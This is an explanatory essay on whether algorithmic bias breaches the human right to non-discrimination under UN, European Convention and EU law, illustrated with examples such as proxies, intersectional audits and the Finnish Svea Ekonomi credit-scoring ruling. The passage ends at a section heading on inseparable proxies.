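# Algorithmic bias as a breach of the human right to non-discrimination

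## The right to non-discrimination and the argument about algorithms

Public authorities and companies use computer programs to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a place at university or a visit from a welfare inspector. Some of these programs produce systematically worse results for women, ethnic minorities or other groups, a pattern that researchers call algorithmic bias. Human rights law has prohibited discrimination since the middle of the twentieth century, and lawyers, UN experts and campaigners argue that the prohibition also covers decisions people make with software. A stronger version of the argument holds that the unequal treatment is itself a breach, and that any loss of a benefit, a job, liberty or medical care adds to that wrong.

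In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right that others not treat them worse because of a protected ground (an attribute such as race, sex, religion or disability) without an objective and reasonable justification.
2. A given system, in the hands of the authority or company that uses it, treats people worse because of such a ground.
3. No objective and reasonable justification exists for the difference.
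4. So the use of the system breaches the right, whatever else the person loses or keeps.
5. If the person also loses something that another right protects, there is a further breach and a greater harm.

In law, an "objective and reasonable justification" means that the decision-maker pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The first premise is a fairly safe claim about law. The second and third concern a particular system in a particular use, so someone has to prove them in each case, and a general finding about algorithms is not enough. Whether the fourth follows from the first three, as it appears to, depends on which treaty the first premise relies on, because the treaties differ.

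### The right in the treaties

The oldest of the modern texts is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 2 promises everyone the rights in the Declaration without distinction on grounds such as race, sex and religion. Article 7 makes all people equal before the law and entitles them to equal protection against discrimination, without tying that protection to a list of other rights.

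The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which is a treaty, unlike the Declaration, has the same two parts. Article 2 obliges each state to secure the rights in the Covenant to everyone without distinction. Article 26 entitles everyone to the equal protection of the law and requires that the law "prohibit any discrimination". It names race, colour, sex, religion, language, opinions, property, birth, and national or social origin as grounds, and adds an open category of "other status".

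The Covenant does not define discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, supplied a definition in *General comment No. 18* (1989), one of the general comments in which it explains how it interprets the Covenant. The Committee drew on two narrower treaties, the 1965 convention on racial discrimination and the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. Both define discrimination as a distinction, exclusion or restriction, based on a ground the treaty covers, whose purpose or effect is to impair people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The race convention also lists "preference", which the Committee kept when it extended the definition to every ground in the Covenant.

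The phrase "purpose or effect" in the Committee's definition matters when software is involved in a decision. A statistical model has no purposes, and the people who built it may have had only innocent ones, but under the definition an effect is enough. The definition covers both direct discrimination, where someone gets worse treatment because of a protected ground, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

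Under the same general comment, equal enjoyment of rights does not require identical treatment. The Covenant itself treats people differently by age, barring death sentences for anyone under 18 and keeping juvenile offenders apart from adults. A state may also favour a disadvantaged group for as long as this is needed to correct discrimination in fact. The UN Human Rights Committee does not count a difference in treatment as discrimination if its criteria are "reasonable and objective" and its aim is legitimate under the Covenant. Premise 3 therefore helps determine whether there is discrimination at all, not only whether a breach already established by premise 2 can be excused. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol No. 12* (2000) uses the same reasoning to explain why that later European protocol needs no separate clause on permitted restrictions.

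Three European texts also prohibit discrimination. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, of 1950, bans discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights, on an open list of grounds much like the Covenant's. Protocol No. 12, which opened for signature in November 2000, extends the ban to "any right set forth by law" and separately forbids public authorities to discriminate against anyone. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the European Union, and its Article 21 lists more grounds than the older treaties, including disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features.

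### Freestanding and accessory guarantees

Some of these guarantees are freestanding, meaning they apply by themselves. Others are accessory and apply only within the subject area of another right. Premise 4 works as stated under a freestanding guarantee, but under an accessory one the claimant needs the further premise that the decision concerned something the treaty protects.

Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the clearest example of a freestanding right to non-discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee calls it "an autonomous right" and contrasts it with Article 2, which prohibits discrimination only in relation to the rights in the Covenant. Article 26 applies in any field that public authorities regulate and protect. If a tax office selects someone for an audit because of their race, that person can therefore rely on Article 26, even though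 the Covenant contains no right about audits.

The Committee's definition of discrimination refers to impairing the enjoyment "of all rights and freedoms", so a critic of premise 4 could argue that someone who keeps every right has not suffered discrimination. The passage on autonomy only partly answers this objection. It establishes that the claimant need not identify another *Covenant* right, but it does not settle whether a difference in treatment that leaves the person no worse off is discrimination. Anyone defending premise 4 in its full strength has to argue for it on other grounds.

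Article 14 of the European Convention is accessory to the Convention's other rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry prepares and which does not bind the judges, the article "has no independent existence". This is less damaging to premise 4 than it may seem, because the Court has softened the requirement in two ways. A claimant need not show that the state breached the other right, and the facts need only fall within the "wider ambit" of that right, which reaches further than the right itself. In the standard example, the Convention does not oblige a state to have appeal courts, but a state that sets them up may not deny some people access without a legitimate reason while granting it to others.

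The same reasoning applies easily to a benefit that a state allocates with the help of a model. There may be no Convention right to the benefit itself, but the Court has treated many welfare payments as falling within the ambit of the right to property, and parental leave as falling within that of the right to private and family life. A police identity check can also fall within the ambit of a Convention right. Strasbourg Observers' *Prohibition of Discrimination* records that in June 2025 the Court found France in breach of Article 14 together with the right to private life in *Seydi and Others*, a racial profiling case. Such cases come close to premise 4, since a street stop may cause the person no loss beyond the stop itself.

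Article 14 still leaves some discrimination uncovered, a gap that Grief's *Non-discrimination under the European Convention on Human Rights* treated as a defect Protocol No. 12 would cure. According to the Council of Europe, the protocol extends protection to rights under national law, rights that follow from a clear duty of a public authority, discretionary decisions such as the award of certain subsidies, and any other act or omission by an authority. If a ministry ranks applicants for a discretionary business grant by a model's score and marks some of them down for their ethnic origin, a rejected applicant might struggle under Article 14 to connect the grant to any Convention right. Under the protocol, the applicant can challenge the discrimination without making that connection.

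Whether an applicant can rely on Protocol No. 12 depends on where they live. The Dutch government's treaty register, in the Verdragenbank's *Protocol No. 12 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, lists twenty parties, including the Netherlands and Spain. Germany and Italy have signed but not ratified it, and France and the United Kingdom are not listed. There is also little case law. In its first judgment on the protocol, *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against constitutional provisions that kept a Roma and a Jewish applicant from standing for the presidency. The Ukrainian bar association НААУ's case-law digest (2026) describes a February 2026 judgment on a similar exclusion.

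Even a freestanding guarantee does not make every difference in treatment a breach. In *Ádám and Others v. Romania* (2020), pupils from the Hungarian minority complained that they had to sit more school-leaving exams than ethnic Romanians over the same number of days. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the case, the judges did not think the inconvenience significant enough to reach the protocol's threshold. This is a difficulty for a literal reading of "whatever else the person loses". A challenge to an automated decision that caused only a trivial disadvantage might fail for the same reason.

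The EU Charter has a different limit. The guide *Scope of EU non-discrimination law* classes Article 21 as freestanding, so a claimant need not invoke another Charter right. But according to the official explanations published by FRA, the article's general ban applies only to the EU's own institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. It may not cover a city's purely local scheme. Article 2 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is an accessory guarantee, which covers discrimination in the exercise of the covenant's rights.

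Premise 5 also has a complication, in the opposite direction. When a case involves both a lost right and unequal treatment, the Strasbourg Court often declares only one breach. Since *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), it has generally seen no need to examine Article 14 after finding a separate breach of another article, unless a clear inequality of treatment is a fundamental aspect of the case. Someone who suffers both wrongs, and so loses more, may therefore receive a judgment that never mentions discrimination. This practice reflects how the Court limits its reasoning and does not refute the premise, but a count of judgments will understate how often the two wrongs occur together.

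### From the treaties to machine learning

None of these texts mentions computers. *The Toronto Declaration: Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, a 2018 statement of principles for governments and companies, explicitly applied them to such systems. Much of the discussion at the time concerned the ethics of artificial intelligence, and the declaration was meant to draw attention to law that already bound states. It adopts the Committee's definition of discrimination word for word, cites Article 26, and concludes that governments must not use tools that discriminate or lead to discriminatory outcomes, or require companies to use them. Human rights treaties do not bind companies as directly, but companies have a responsibility to respect rights and should not deploy a system where the risk of discrimination is too high to mitigate.

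Two years later, E. Tendayi Achiume brought the argument to the UN Human Rights Council as its special rapporteur on racism, an independent expert role. In *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, Achiume (2020) distinguished systems whose users act from open prejudice, systems that unintentionally burden a racial group, and combinations of the two that affect people in every area of life. Her evidence included a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one.

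Achiume's case is broader than the five premises, which concern one system and one right-holder at a time, as a court case would. She regards discrimination by software as primarily a political, social and economic problem, and doubts that engineers can solve it with better models. If she is right, a state could win every individual case about its algorithms even if its use of them is discriminatory as a whole. The narrower argument still has the advantage that a single claimant can prove it.

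### How a model turns records into a score

Knowing how such a system works helps to prove premise 2. Most of the disputes concern a statistical model that developers fit to records of past cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains the process with the example of a spam filter. People label old messages as spam or not spam. The computer then finds which features, such as a phrase about weight-loss pills or a certain sender address, are correlated with the label "spam". These correlations make up the model.

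A model that scores people works the same way. The developers choose an outcome to predict, such as fraud or a missed loan repayment, and collect old files in which that outcome is on record. Each file also holds facts about the person: age, income, address, length of employment. In the simplest design the model gives every fact a weight and adds up the results:

score = starting value + (weight 1 × fact 1) + (weight 2 × fact 2) + …

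Training means adjusting the weights until the scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then score a new person from the same kinds of facts. A risk score of 30% means, roughly, that about three in ten past people with similar data had the outcome on their record. The organisation then sets a threshold and either acts on everyone above it or passes the list to an employee who decides. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns against giving too much weight to the employee's role, because people tend to follow a computer's advice, and an official without the time or skill to question a score may just approve it.

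Bias can enter this procedure at almost every stage, even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, goes through the stages in order, starting with the choice of outcome. An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees must decide what good means. If the employer picks punctuality, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, live further out and depend on unreliable trains, the model will give them lower scores, even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

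Bias can also come from the labels in the old files. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far too many applicants built a program to sort them, modelled on its admissions decisions from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it reproduced the bias in the selectors' past decisions.

Training data can also be skewed by who gets investigated. Police who concentrate on one neighbourhood will record more crime there, whatever the true rate. Suppose 5% of benefit claimants commit fraud in each of two districts, and inspectors have checked 40% of claimants in the first, where many immigrants live, and 10% in the second. If they pick at random within each district and catch every fraud they check, the files will show 20 frauds per 1,000 claimants in the first district and 5 per 1,000 in the second. A model trained on those files,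 with every unchecked claimant treated as honest, will rate the first district four times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If the agency then moves its inspectors to wherever scores are high, the next batch of files will show a wider gap. In *How and why algorithms discriminate*, Pannatier and Daviet describe this feedback loop in predictive policing and add that one flawed system can affect as many people as there are decisions that rely on it.

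Bias can also enter through the data that developers choose to give the model, and through proxies in that data. A proxy is seemingly neutral data that is linked to a protected ground and can stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in separate areas. Removing ethnicity from the data does little good if the postcode remains. A proxy can also be a genuinely relevant criterion, as Achiume notes, which makes the problem harder. Finally, someone can deliberately build or use a system to discriminate, and use the neutral-looking data to hide it.

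### Why bias and discrimination are different things

A measurement of bias does not settle premise 2, because bias and discrimination are concepts from different fields and each can occur without the other. *Algorithmic discrimination*, an encyclopedia entry (Berendt, 2020), calls an algorithm biased against a population group if it systematically produces less desirable outcomes for that group, in either its predictions or its error rates. Bias in this sense is a statistical pattern, whereas discrimination is a legal conclusion about how people were treated, whether a protected ground was involved, and whether the treatment lacked a justification.

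Even in the statistical sense, whether an algorithm is biased depends on how it is used. An algorithm that classifies women as earning less than men may accurately describe an unfair labour market, and Berendt would not call it biased. If an employer uses the same algorithm, unchanged, to propose salaries, it becomes biased. Premise 2 therefore has to refer to a system in use, and a laboratory test of the model alone cannot establish it.

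Bias without discrimination is common. A breast cancer screening program that invites far more women than men treats the sexes very differently, but for an obvious medical reason. A lender's model may give worse scores to people who have missed payments, which systematically disadvantages a group that no treaty names as such.

Discrimination is easy to overlook when an audit finds no bias in the software. Pannatier and Daviet give the example of facial recognition used to pick out Black people in a crowd. A police force that used it this way would be singling people out by race even if the software were equally accurate for every face. Averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose a bank's formula deducts points for being a woman, but the women who apply have better repayment histories than the men. The two effects may cancel, so that the bank approves both sexes at the same rate. An audit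 that compared approval rates would find no difference, yet every woman would score lower than a man with an otherwise identical file.

An audit result is evidence for premise 2, and sometimes very good evidence, but a claimant must still connect it to a ground that the law protects. Machine learning makes this harder because a model can sort people into classes that have no name. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most non-discrimination statutes do not apply to such classes if they are unrelated to a protected characteristic, however unfair the result, and he concludes that new rules are probably necessary. The human rights treaties are less rigid because their lists of grounds are open-ended, beginning with "such as" or ending in "other status", though there is some dispute about how much this wording covers.

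## Which attributes the right protects

Every risk score ranks some people below others, but most of these differences do not engage the right to non-discrimination. Premise 2 requires a protected ground, and treaties and statutes differ in which attributes they recognize as protected.

Suppose a lender notices that people who browse its website at night miss more repayments, and starts charging them a higher interest rate. Suppose also that these customers are no more likely than others to be women, elderly or from an ethnic minority. Real companies have used similar criteria. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) mentions credit assessments that depended on how fast borrowers scrolled through a website and whether they used capital letters in forms. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers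 that charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, as in 4A.

### Closed, open and hybrid lists

Dutch law professors Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort non-discrimination laws by how they list the protected grounds. The European Union's equality directives, which member states must write into national law, have closed lists. The Racial Equality Directive covers racial or ethnic origin, two other directives cover sex, and the Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though only at work. None covers browsing habits, so the night browsers have no claim under these directives. Customers whom the lender openly charged more because of their religion would have no claim either, because the directive that covers religion does not apply to loans. National law may fill that gap.

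The Court of Justice of the European Union has refused to add to these lists. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), it declined to add sickness. In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that obesity is not a ground in itself, and that an obese worker is protected only if the obesity amounts to a disability. Wachter thinks it unrealistic to expect the same court to protect dog owners or video gamers, and people who browse at night are no more likely to be protected. However, a closed list gives companies certainty. They know in advance which grounds to avoid, and for direct discrimination the directives mostly allow only the exceptions they name, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

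An open clause names no grounds. Article 20 of the EU Charter, for example, makes everyone equal before the law. It has the same limited reach as Article 21, so the night browsers would need a similarly worded national clause that also bound companies. They could then complain as easily as someone the lender had charged more because of ethnicity. The lender would have to justify the difference, and its repayment records might well be enough.

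Article 14 of the European Convention and Article 21 of the Charter are hybrids, which Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call "semi-closed". They list examples and leave room for more, in Article 14 with the words "other status". The European Court of Human Rights reads those words in light of the examples, so they do not cover every difference between people. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) quotes the Court's further requirement that the difference rest on "an identifiable characteristic". Night browsing is identifiable, since the lender's server logs record it, but it has little in common with religion or birth. The claim would probably fail for that reason. The customers would also have to connect it to another Convention right and show that the state should have protected them from the lender.

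The Court does not protect all grounds on a hybrid list equally. A state needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation. In *Bah v. the United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned immigration status, the Court regarded that status as partly a matter of choice and accepted a justification more readily. If night browsing did count as a status, a court would surely examine differences in treatment based on it even less strictly.

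### Groups that no law names

Night browsers are easy to describe, but there is no ordinary word for people whose photographs share a pattern of pixels, or who click through a website in a similar way. Wachter uses the term "algorithmic groups" both for groups like these and for understandable but unprotected ones, such as dog owners. She finds that neither kind fits the usual reasons for protecting a group. Scholars tend to look for a trait that people cannot or should not have to change, for past oppression or lasting disadvantage, and for social salience, meaning that membership affects how others treat a person in many parts of life. Tal Zarsky, one of the scholars she discusses, excludes "sleeping habits", which are very close to night browsing, from legal protection because they are not central to self-determination.

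Wachter argues that the law should protect groups created by algorithms. In her view, discrimination law exists so that people can plan their lives and obtain basic goods such as education, work and credit, and an obscure criterion can prevent this as effectively as prejudice can. She uses the term "artificial immutability" for cases where people cannot change a trait because they do not know that it counts or what it means.

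She gives five causes of it, and four apply to the lender. Customers may not know that the hour matters (opacity), or may learn only that the lender considers "online behaviour" (vagueness). The lender may move the cut-off next month (instability), and its server logs each visit without the customer doing anything (involuntariness and invisibility). The fifth cause, the lack of a social concept, does not apply because anyone can understand what browsing at night means.

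The example also shows a problem with the theory. If the lender published its rule, most customers could apply in the morning, and the trait would no longer be immutable in any sense. A nurse on permanent night shifts might be unable to do so. Wachter answers that disclosure only helps people who can act on it, so legal protection should depend on how much control a person has over the criterion. That test is reasonable, but it would give the nurse a claim and leave most other night browsers without one.

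The opposing view is that a right which protects every grouping has little content left. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the general principle of equality "rather empty", since it has no moral content of its own and lets people challenge any difference in treatment, even a slightly higher tax on one type of car. Non-discrimination law has the narrower purpose of keeping prejudice out of important decisions and protecting people whom society has stigmatised or excluded. If the law protects people who browse at night, it must also protect anyone whom a company has put in the wrong price bracket, and the prohibition of discrimination becomes a general right to rational treatment. Many of the scholars Wachter surveys doubt that private companies have a duty to treat people rationally.

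This objection seems right about most night browsers. They pay more, but nobody looks down on them, and the next lender may not treat them the same way. The objection is less decisive against Wachter's proposal as a whole, because she leaves open whether a particular use of such a trait is justified, and a court could dismiss trivial complaints at that stage. This would still mean a great deal of litigation about harmless distinctions. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see some value even in that, since apparently futile cases may help courts discover patterns that are worse than they look. They favour a hybrid list with an open possibility of justification, and accept that companies would have less certainty.

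Some cases fall between the two views. Tarunabh Khaitan, another theorist whom Wachter discusses, does not require a history of oppression, but he does require disadvantage that is substantial, lasting and usually present in more than one area of life. If lenders, insurers and employers all bought the same score, people with low scores could come close to meeting that test, even if they had never thought of themselves as a group. Another example is genetic predisposition, which the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using to discriminate, although the people it protects were not a traditionally stigmatised group. Such cases support Wachter's claim that people need not be stigmatised before they are protected, though in the genetic case a legislature chose and defined the ground.

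### Poverty and receipt of benefits

Poverty is the most important of the intermediate cases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that demands a €1,000 deposit from people who have a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born within a certain range of years, because 5% of them have left without paying their debts. Everyone else pays €100. The group has the same ethnic make-up and share of women as the country, but most of its members are poor. The higher deposit therefore mostly affects people who can least afford it, and the EU directives do not list poverty as a protected ground.

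The treaties cover more, since Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Charter both mention "property" and "social origin". In a handbook, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Strasbourg Court extend social origin to a person's social situation, including poverty and homelessness. Wachter notes that Quebec's legislation goes further and protects "social condition". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that courts could gradually come to treat low socioeconomic status as a suspect ground, so that unequal treatment based on it would need very weighty reasons. Scholars still disagree, however, about whether low-income groups face the kind of stereotyping that would support this change.

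Recognising a ground does not forbid every use of it, which matters for poverty because lenders have to consider income and welfare states routinely treat people differently by income. A court could accept poverty as a status, let a bank consider whether an applicant can afford the repayments, and still reject a rule that made poor customers pay more for no good reason.

Receipt of benefits is easier to define than poverty, because an official file records it. If a landlord's screening software rejected everyone on benefits, the rejected tenants could at least point to an identifiable status. But a benefits agency's fraud model scores only people who receive benefits, so someone challenging it needs a ground that separates some recipients from others, such as disability or low income. This is one of the issues in the French benefits case.

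### Perceived attributes and association

The right also protects people who are wrongly thought to have a protected attribute. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), police at a checkpoint had orders to turn back Chechens. Russian identity papers did not record ethnicity, so the order also affected people whom officers took to be Chechen. The European Court of Human Rights held that discrimination based on perceived ethnicity is racial discrimination. This matters when software infers attributes from other data. If a company guesses ethnicity from surnames and charges more to people it classes as Turkish, a customer it wrongly classes as Turkish is also charged more because of perceived ethnicity.

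The right can also protect people who are treated worse because of someone else's attribute. In *Coleman* (2008), an employee said that her employer had treated her worse because her child was disabled, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the Employment Equality Directive could protect her although she was not disabled herself. The court extended this reasoning to ethnicity in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, and a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could still rely on the Racial Equality Directive. By the same reasoning, if a lender gives everyone in a district a lower score because Roma live there, residents who are not Roma can complain too.

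Discrimination by association lets more people bring a claim, but it does not add protected grounds. The *Coleman* judgment confirmed that the directive's list of grounds is exhaustive. Wachter gives the example of a lender that is likely to reject applicants whose Facebook friends have defaulted on loans. The lender judges these applicants by their friends' records, but a bad repayment record is not a protected ground.

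### Intersectional discrimination

Sometimes the disadvantage attaches to a combination of grounds and disappears when each is examined alone. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves the following numbers:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| White applicants | 260 of 400 (65%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
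| All applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

An audit by sex finds that the bank approves 60% of women and 60% of men, and an audit by race finds the same rate for each group. Yet the bank approves only 40% of Black women, half the rate for Black men and well below the rate for white women. Neither audit shows this because the high rate for Black men raises the average for Black applicants, and the high rate for white women raises the average for women.

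A closed list of protected attributes gives weak protection against discrimination based on a combination of them. In *Parris* (2016), a pension scheme provided for a surviving partner only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris, a gay man, had passed that age before Irish law recognised civil partnerships. He argued that age and sexual orientation together explained his disadvantage, but the EU's Court of Justice refused to create a combined category where neither ground established discrimination by itself. On that reasoning, the bank could answer a Black woman's claim by showing that the figure is 60% for both women and men, and 60% for both racial groups. Her lawyer might try to restrict the comparison to Black applicants, among whom women do half as well as men, and her claim could depend on whether the court accepted that.

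Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that exceptions to the ban on discrimination cause a problem because legislatures write them for one ground at a time. For example, a religious employer may be allowed to prefer members of its own faith. If it rejects a lesbian Muslim applicant because of the combination, it is unclear whether that exception applies. With a hybrid or open list, a court does not have to choose between the two grounds. It can treat the combination as the ground and ask the employer to justify the treatment as a whole.

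### The Council of Europe's 2026 list

On 4 March 2026 the Council of Europe's governments adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), a non-binding text that addresses several of these problems. Its hybrid list of grounds is introduced by "such as" and covers "actual or perceived" characteristics or status. It repeats the grounds named in Article 14 and adds others, including age, disability, state of health, nationality, marriage, being a migrant or refugee, and several that concern gender and sexuality. The inclusion of state of health contrasts with the EU court's decision on sickness in *Chacón Navas*.

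The list does not name poverty or receipt of benefits, so a poor claimant would still have to argue from property, social origin or the open wording. Poverty was not a priority for the drafters either. According to the Council of Europe's web page *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the recommendation focuses on sex and gender; racism; and sexual orientation, gender identity and expression, and sex characteristics.

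The recommendation departs from *Parris* on combined grounds by telling states to pay particular attention to "multiple and intersectional discrimination". The German version of the explanatory memorandum, the Council of Europe's *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1 des Ministerkomitees an die Mitgliedstaaten* (2026), explains that overlapping grounds can produce distinct experiences and vulnerabilities, and that looking at them together can reveal discrimination that would otherwise go unnoticed. It also cites recent EU directives on pay transparency and equality bodies as recognising intersectional discrimination.

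The Council of Europe recommendation covers proxies in the same paragraph as the grounds, and defines discrimination by proxy as discrimination on the basis of seemingly neutral information that is "related to or correlated with a protected characteristic". This definition does not cover the night browsers as described so far, because their browsing hours correlate with no protected characteristic. If most of them were migrants who clean offices until midnight, their browsing hours would fit the definition. Much other information would fit too, because almost every fact in a large enough data set correlates slightly with sex, age or origin, and the paragraph sets no minimum strength for the link. Courts need stricter legal tests to decide how closely a proxy must be linked to a protected characteristic.

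## When an algorithm treats a person worse because of an attribute

Direct discrimination legally requires the closest link between a criterion and a protected ground. EU and British law rarely allow a decision-maker to justify it, so it matters a great deal whether a biased model counts as direct discrimination or as a neutral rule with unequal effects.

### The elements of direct discrimination

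Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. A claimant therefore has to show worse treatment, a comparison with someone else, and a causal link between the treatment and the ground.

Worse treatment can take many forms. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, list refusal of entry to a shop, a smaller pension and verbal abuse among the examples. When a model is involved, the worse treatment is usually a lower score and its consequences. A claimant is most likely to succeed if the lower score changed the decision, for example by pushing a loan application below the approval threshold.

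The comparison can be with an imaginary person, because the definition covers how the decision-maker "would" have treated someone else. A woman whose manager passed her over for promotion may have to ask a court to guess how the manager would have treated an otherwise identical man. If a model made the decision, there is less need to guess, because an expert with access to it can change only the entry for sex in her file and run it again.

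The attribute need not be the only or main cause of the treatment, but it must have had a significant influence. It must also be a reason for the treatment, not just part of the background. In a British case, *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman. The tribunal rejected the claim because the manager dismissed her over the breakup.

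In a scoring system, the ground can influence the decision in two places. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, describe a decision-maker who picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

expected value of *a* = sum over all outcomes *y* of [ u(*y*, *a*) × p(*y* | *x*) ]

Here p(*y* | *x*) is the estimated probability of an outcome *y*, such as repayment or default, given the applicant's data *x*, and u(*y*, *a*) is how much the decision-maker gains or loses from taking action *a* if *y* follows. A lender discriminates through p if its formula deducts points for being a woman. It discriminates through u if it calculates the probability the same way for everyone but requires an 80% chance of repayment from men and a 90% chance from women. An auditor who looked only at the scores, and not at the thresholds, would miss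 the second kind of discrimination.

Motive is irrelevant. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people who had reached the state pension age swim for free in its pool. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay when a woman of the same age did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated against men. A real statistical difference between groups is not much of a defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled out insurance premiums based on sex, even though sex helps predict claims.

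American law is narrower because disparate treatment, its counterpart to direct discrimination, requires either an intention to discriminate or an explicit classification by the attribute. According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of the model, unless someone chose the other inputs in order to harm a group. This assumption is not safe in Europe. Cases on the directives are also a reasonable guide to the European Convention on Human Rights because, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the two define direct discrimination in similar terms, though their rules on justification differ.

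### The attribute as an input

The simplest case is a formula that awards points for the attribute itself. In July 2015, a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give reasons.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company used a score based on the man's sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. The points he received depended on how common bad credit records were among people in the same groups. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

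Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in decision 216/2017. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice from the Finnish authorities republished by the European Data Protection Board, dates the decision to 21 March 2018. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable if the company did not change its policy within six months. *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as "direct multiple discrimination" because several grounds worked together. The company's country manager told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that it would appeal and that lenders must be free to decide whom they lend to. The company did not appeal, and the decision is final.

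Sargeant and Magnusson describe the tribunal's reasoning on each ground. EU law already barred the use of sex as an actuarial factor in financial services. Scoring people by mother tongue in effect separated them along ethnic lines. The lender had not shown that living in a certain area indicated anything about an individual resident's ability to repay. Age might have been relevant in assessing young applicants, but the tribunal did not accept how the lender had used it. The tribunal considered such justifications because Finnish law leaves more room for justifying direct discrimination than British law does.

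The tribunal also objected more generally to lenders deciding solely by a model of how other people behave. It accepted that a lender may check creditworthiness, but held that this means looking at the applicant's own credit history, income and assets. This objection goes well beyond direct discrimination, since even a model that used only an applicant's missed payments would judge them by how other people behaved. A claimant in another country would do better to rely on the narrower finding that a different sex or mother tongue would have changed the lender's decision.

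The man belonged to the country's linguistic majority, and his sex counted against him. In a statement that Equinet published, the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, concluded that anybody can suffer discrimination. Direct discrimination is symmetrical in that a claimant need not belong to a disadvantaged group.

*Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026), an opinion by Estonia's equality commissioner, concerns a company that uses sex in some of its credit-risk models. The complainant, who had worked on one of the models, said that it gave women higher scores. The company said that using sex was statistically justified and reduced errors in both directions, and pointed out that it only sold scores and left the decisions to lenders. The commissioner replied that the scores still affect people's access to credit, and that Estonian law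 does not allow lenders to distinguish by sex when they assess creditworthiness.

Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), reported that some credit institutions had never checked the criteria in their scoring models against equality law. In another review, FIN-FSA found that some lenders used gender or native language to assess credit risk.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the attribute from the data may leave a model's results almost unchanged. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had deleted mother tongue but kept a record of whether each customer used the Finnish or the Swedish version of a shop's website. If 95% of Swedish speakers and almost no Finnish speakers chose the Swedish version, a model trained on the new data would give nearly the same points to nearly the same people, though its formula would no longer refer to mother tongue. A court would have to decide whether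 to treat the choice of website as equivalent to mother tongue or as a neutral criterion, which the lender could try to justify.

Sargeant and Magnusson blame the formalism of American law for much of the advice to delete protected attributes. British law prohibits treating people worse because of these attributes, but it does not generally prohibit a decision-maker from knowing or considering them. Deleting them may make a model less accurate without removing the disparity. Sargeant and Magnusson think including an attribute may be lawful if it improves accuracy and leaves nobody with that attribute worse off, though British regulators and courts have given no guidance on this.

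### Proxies that are inseparable from the attribute

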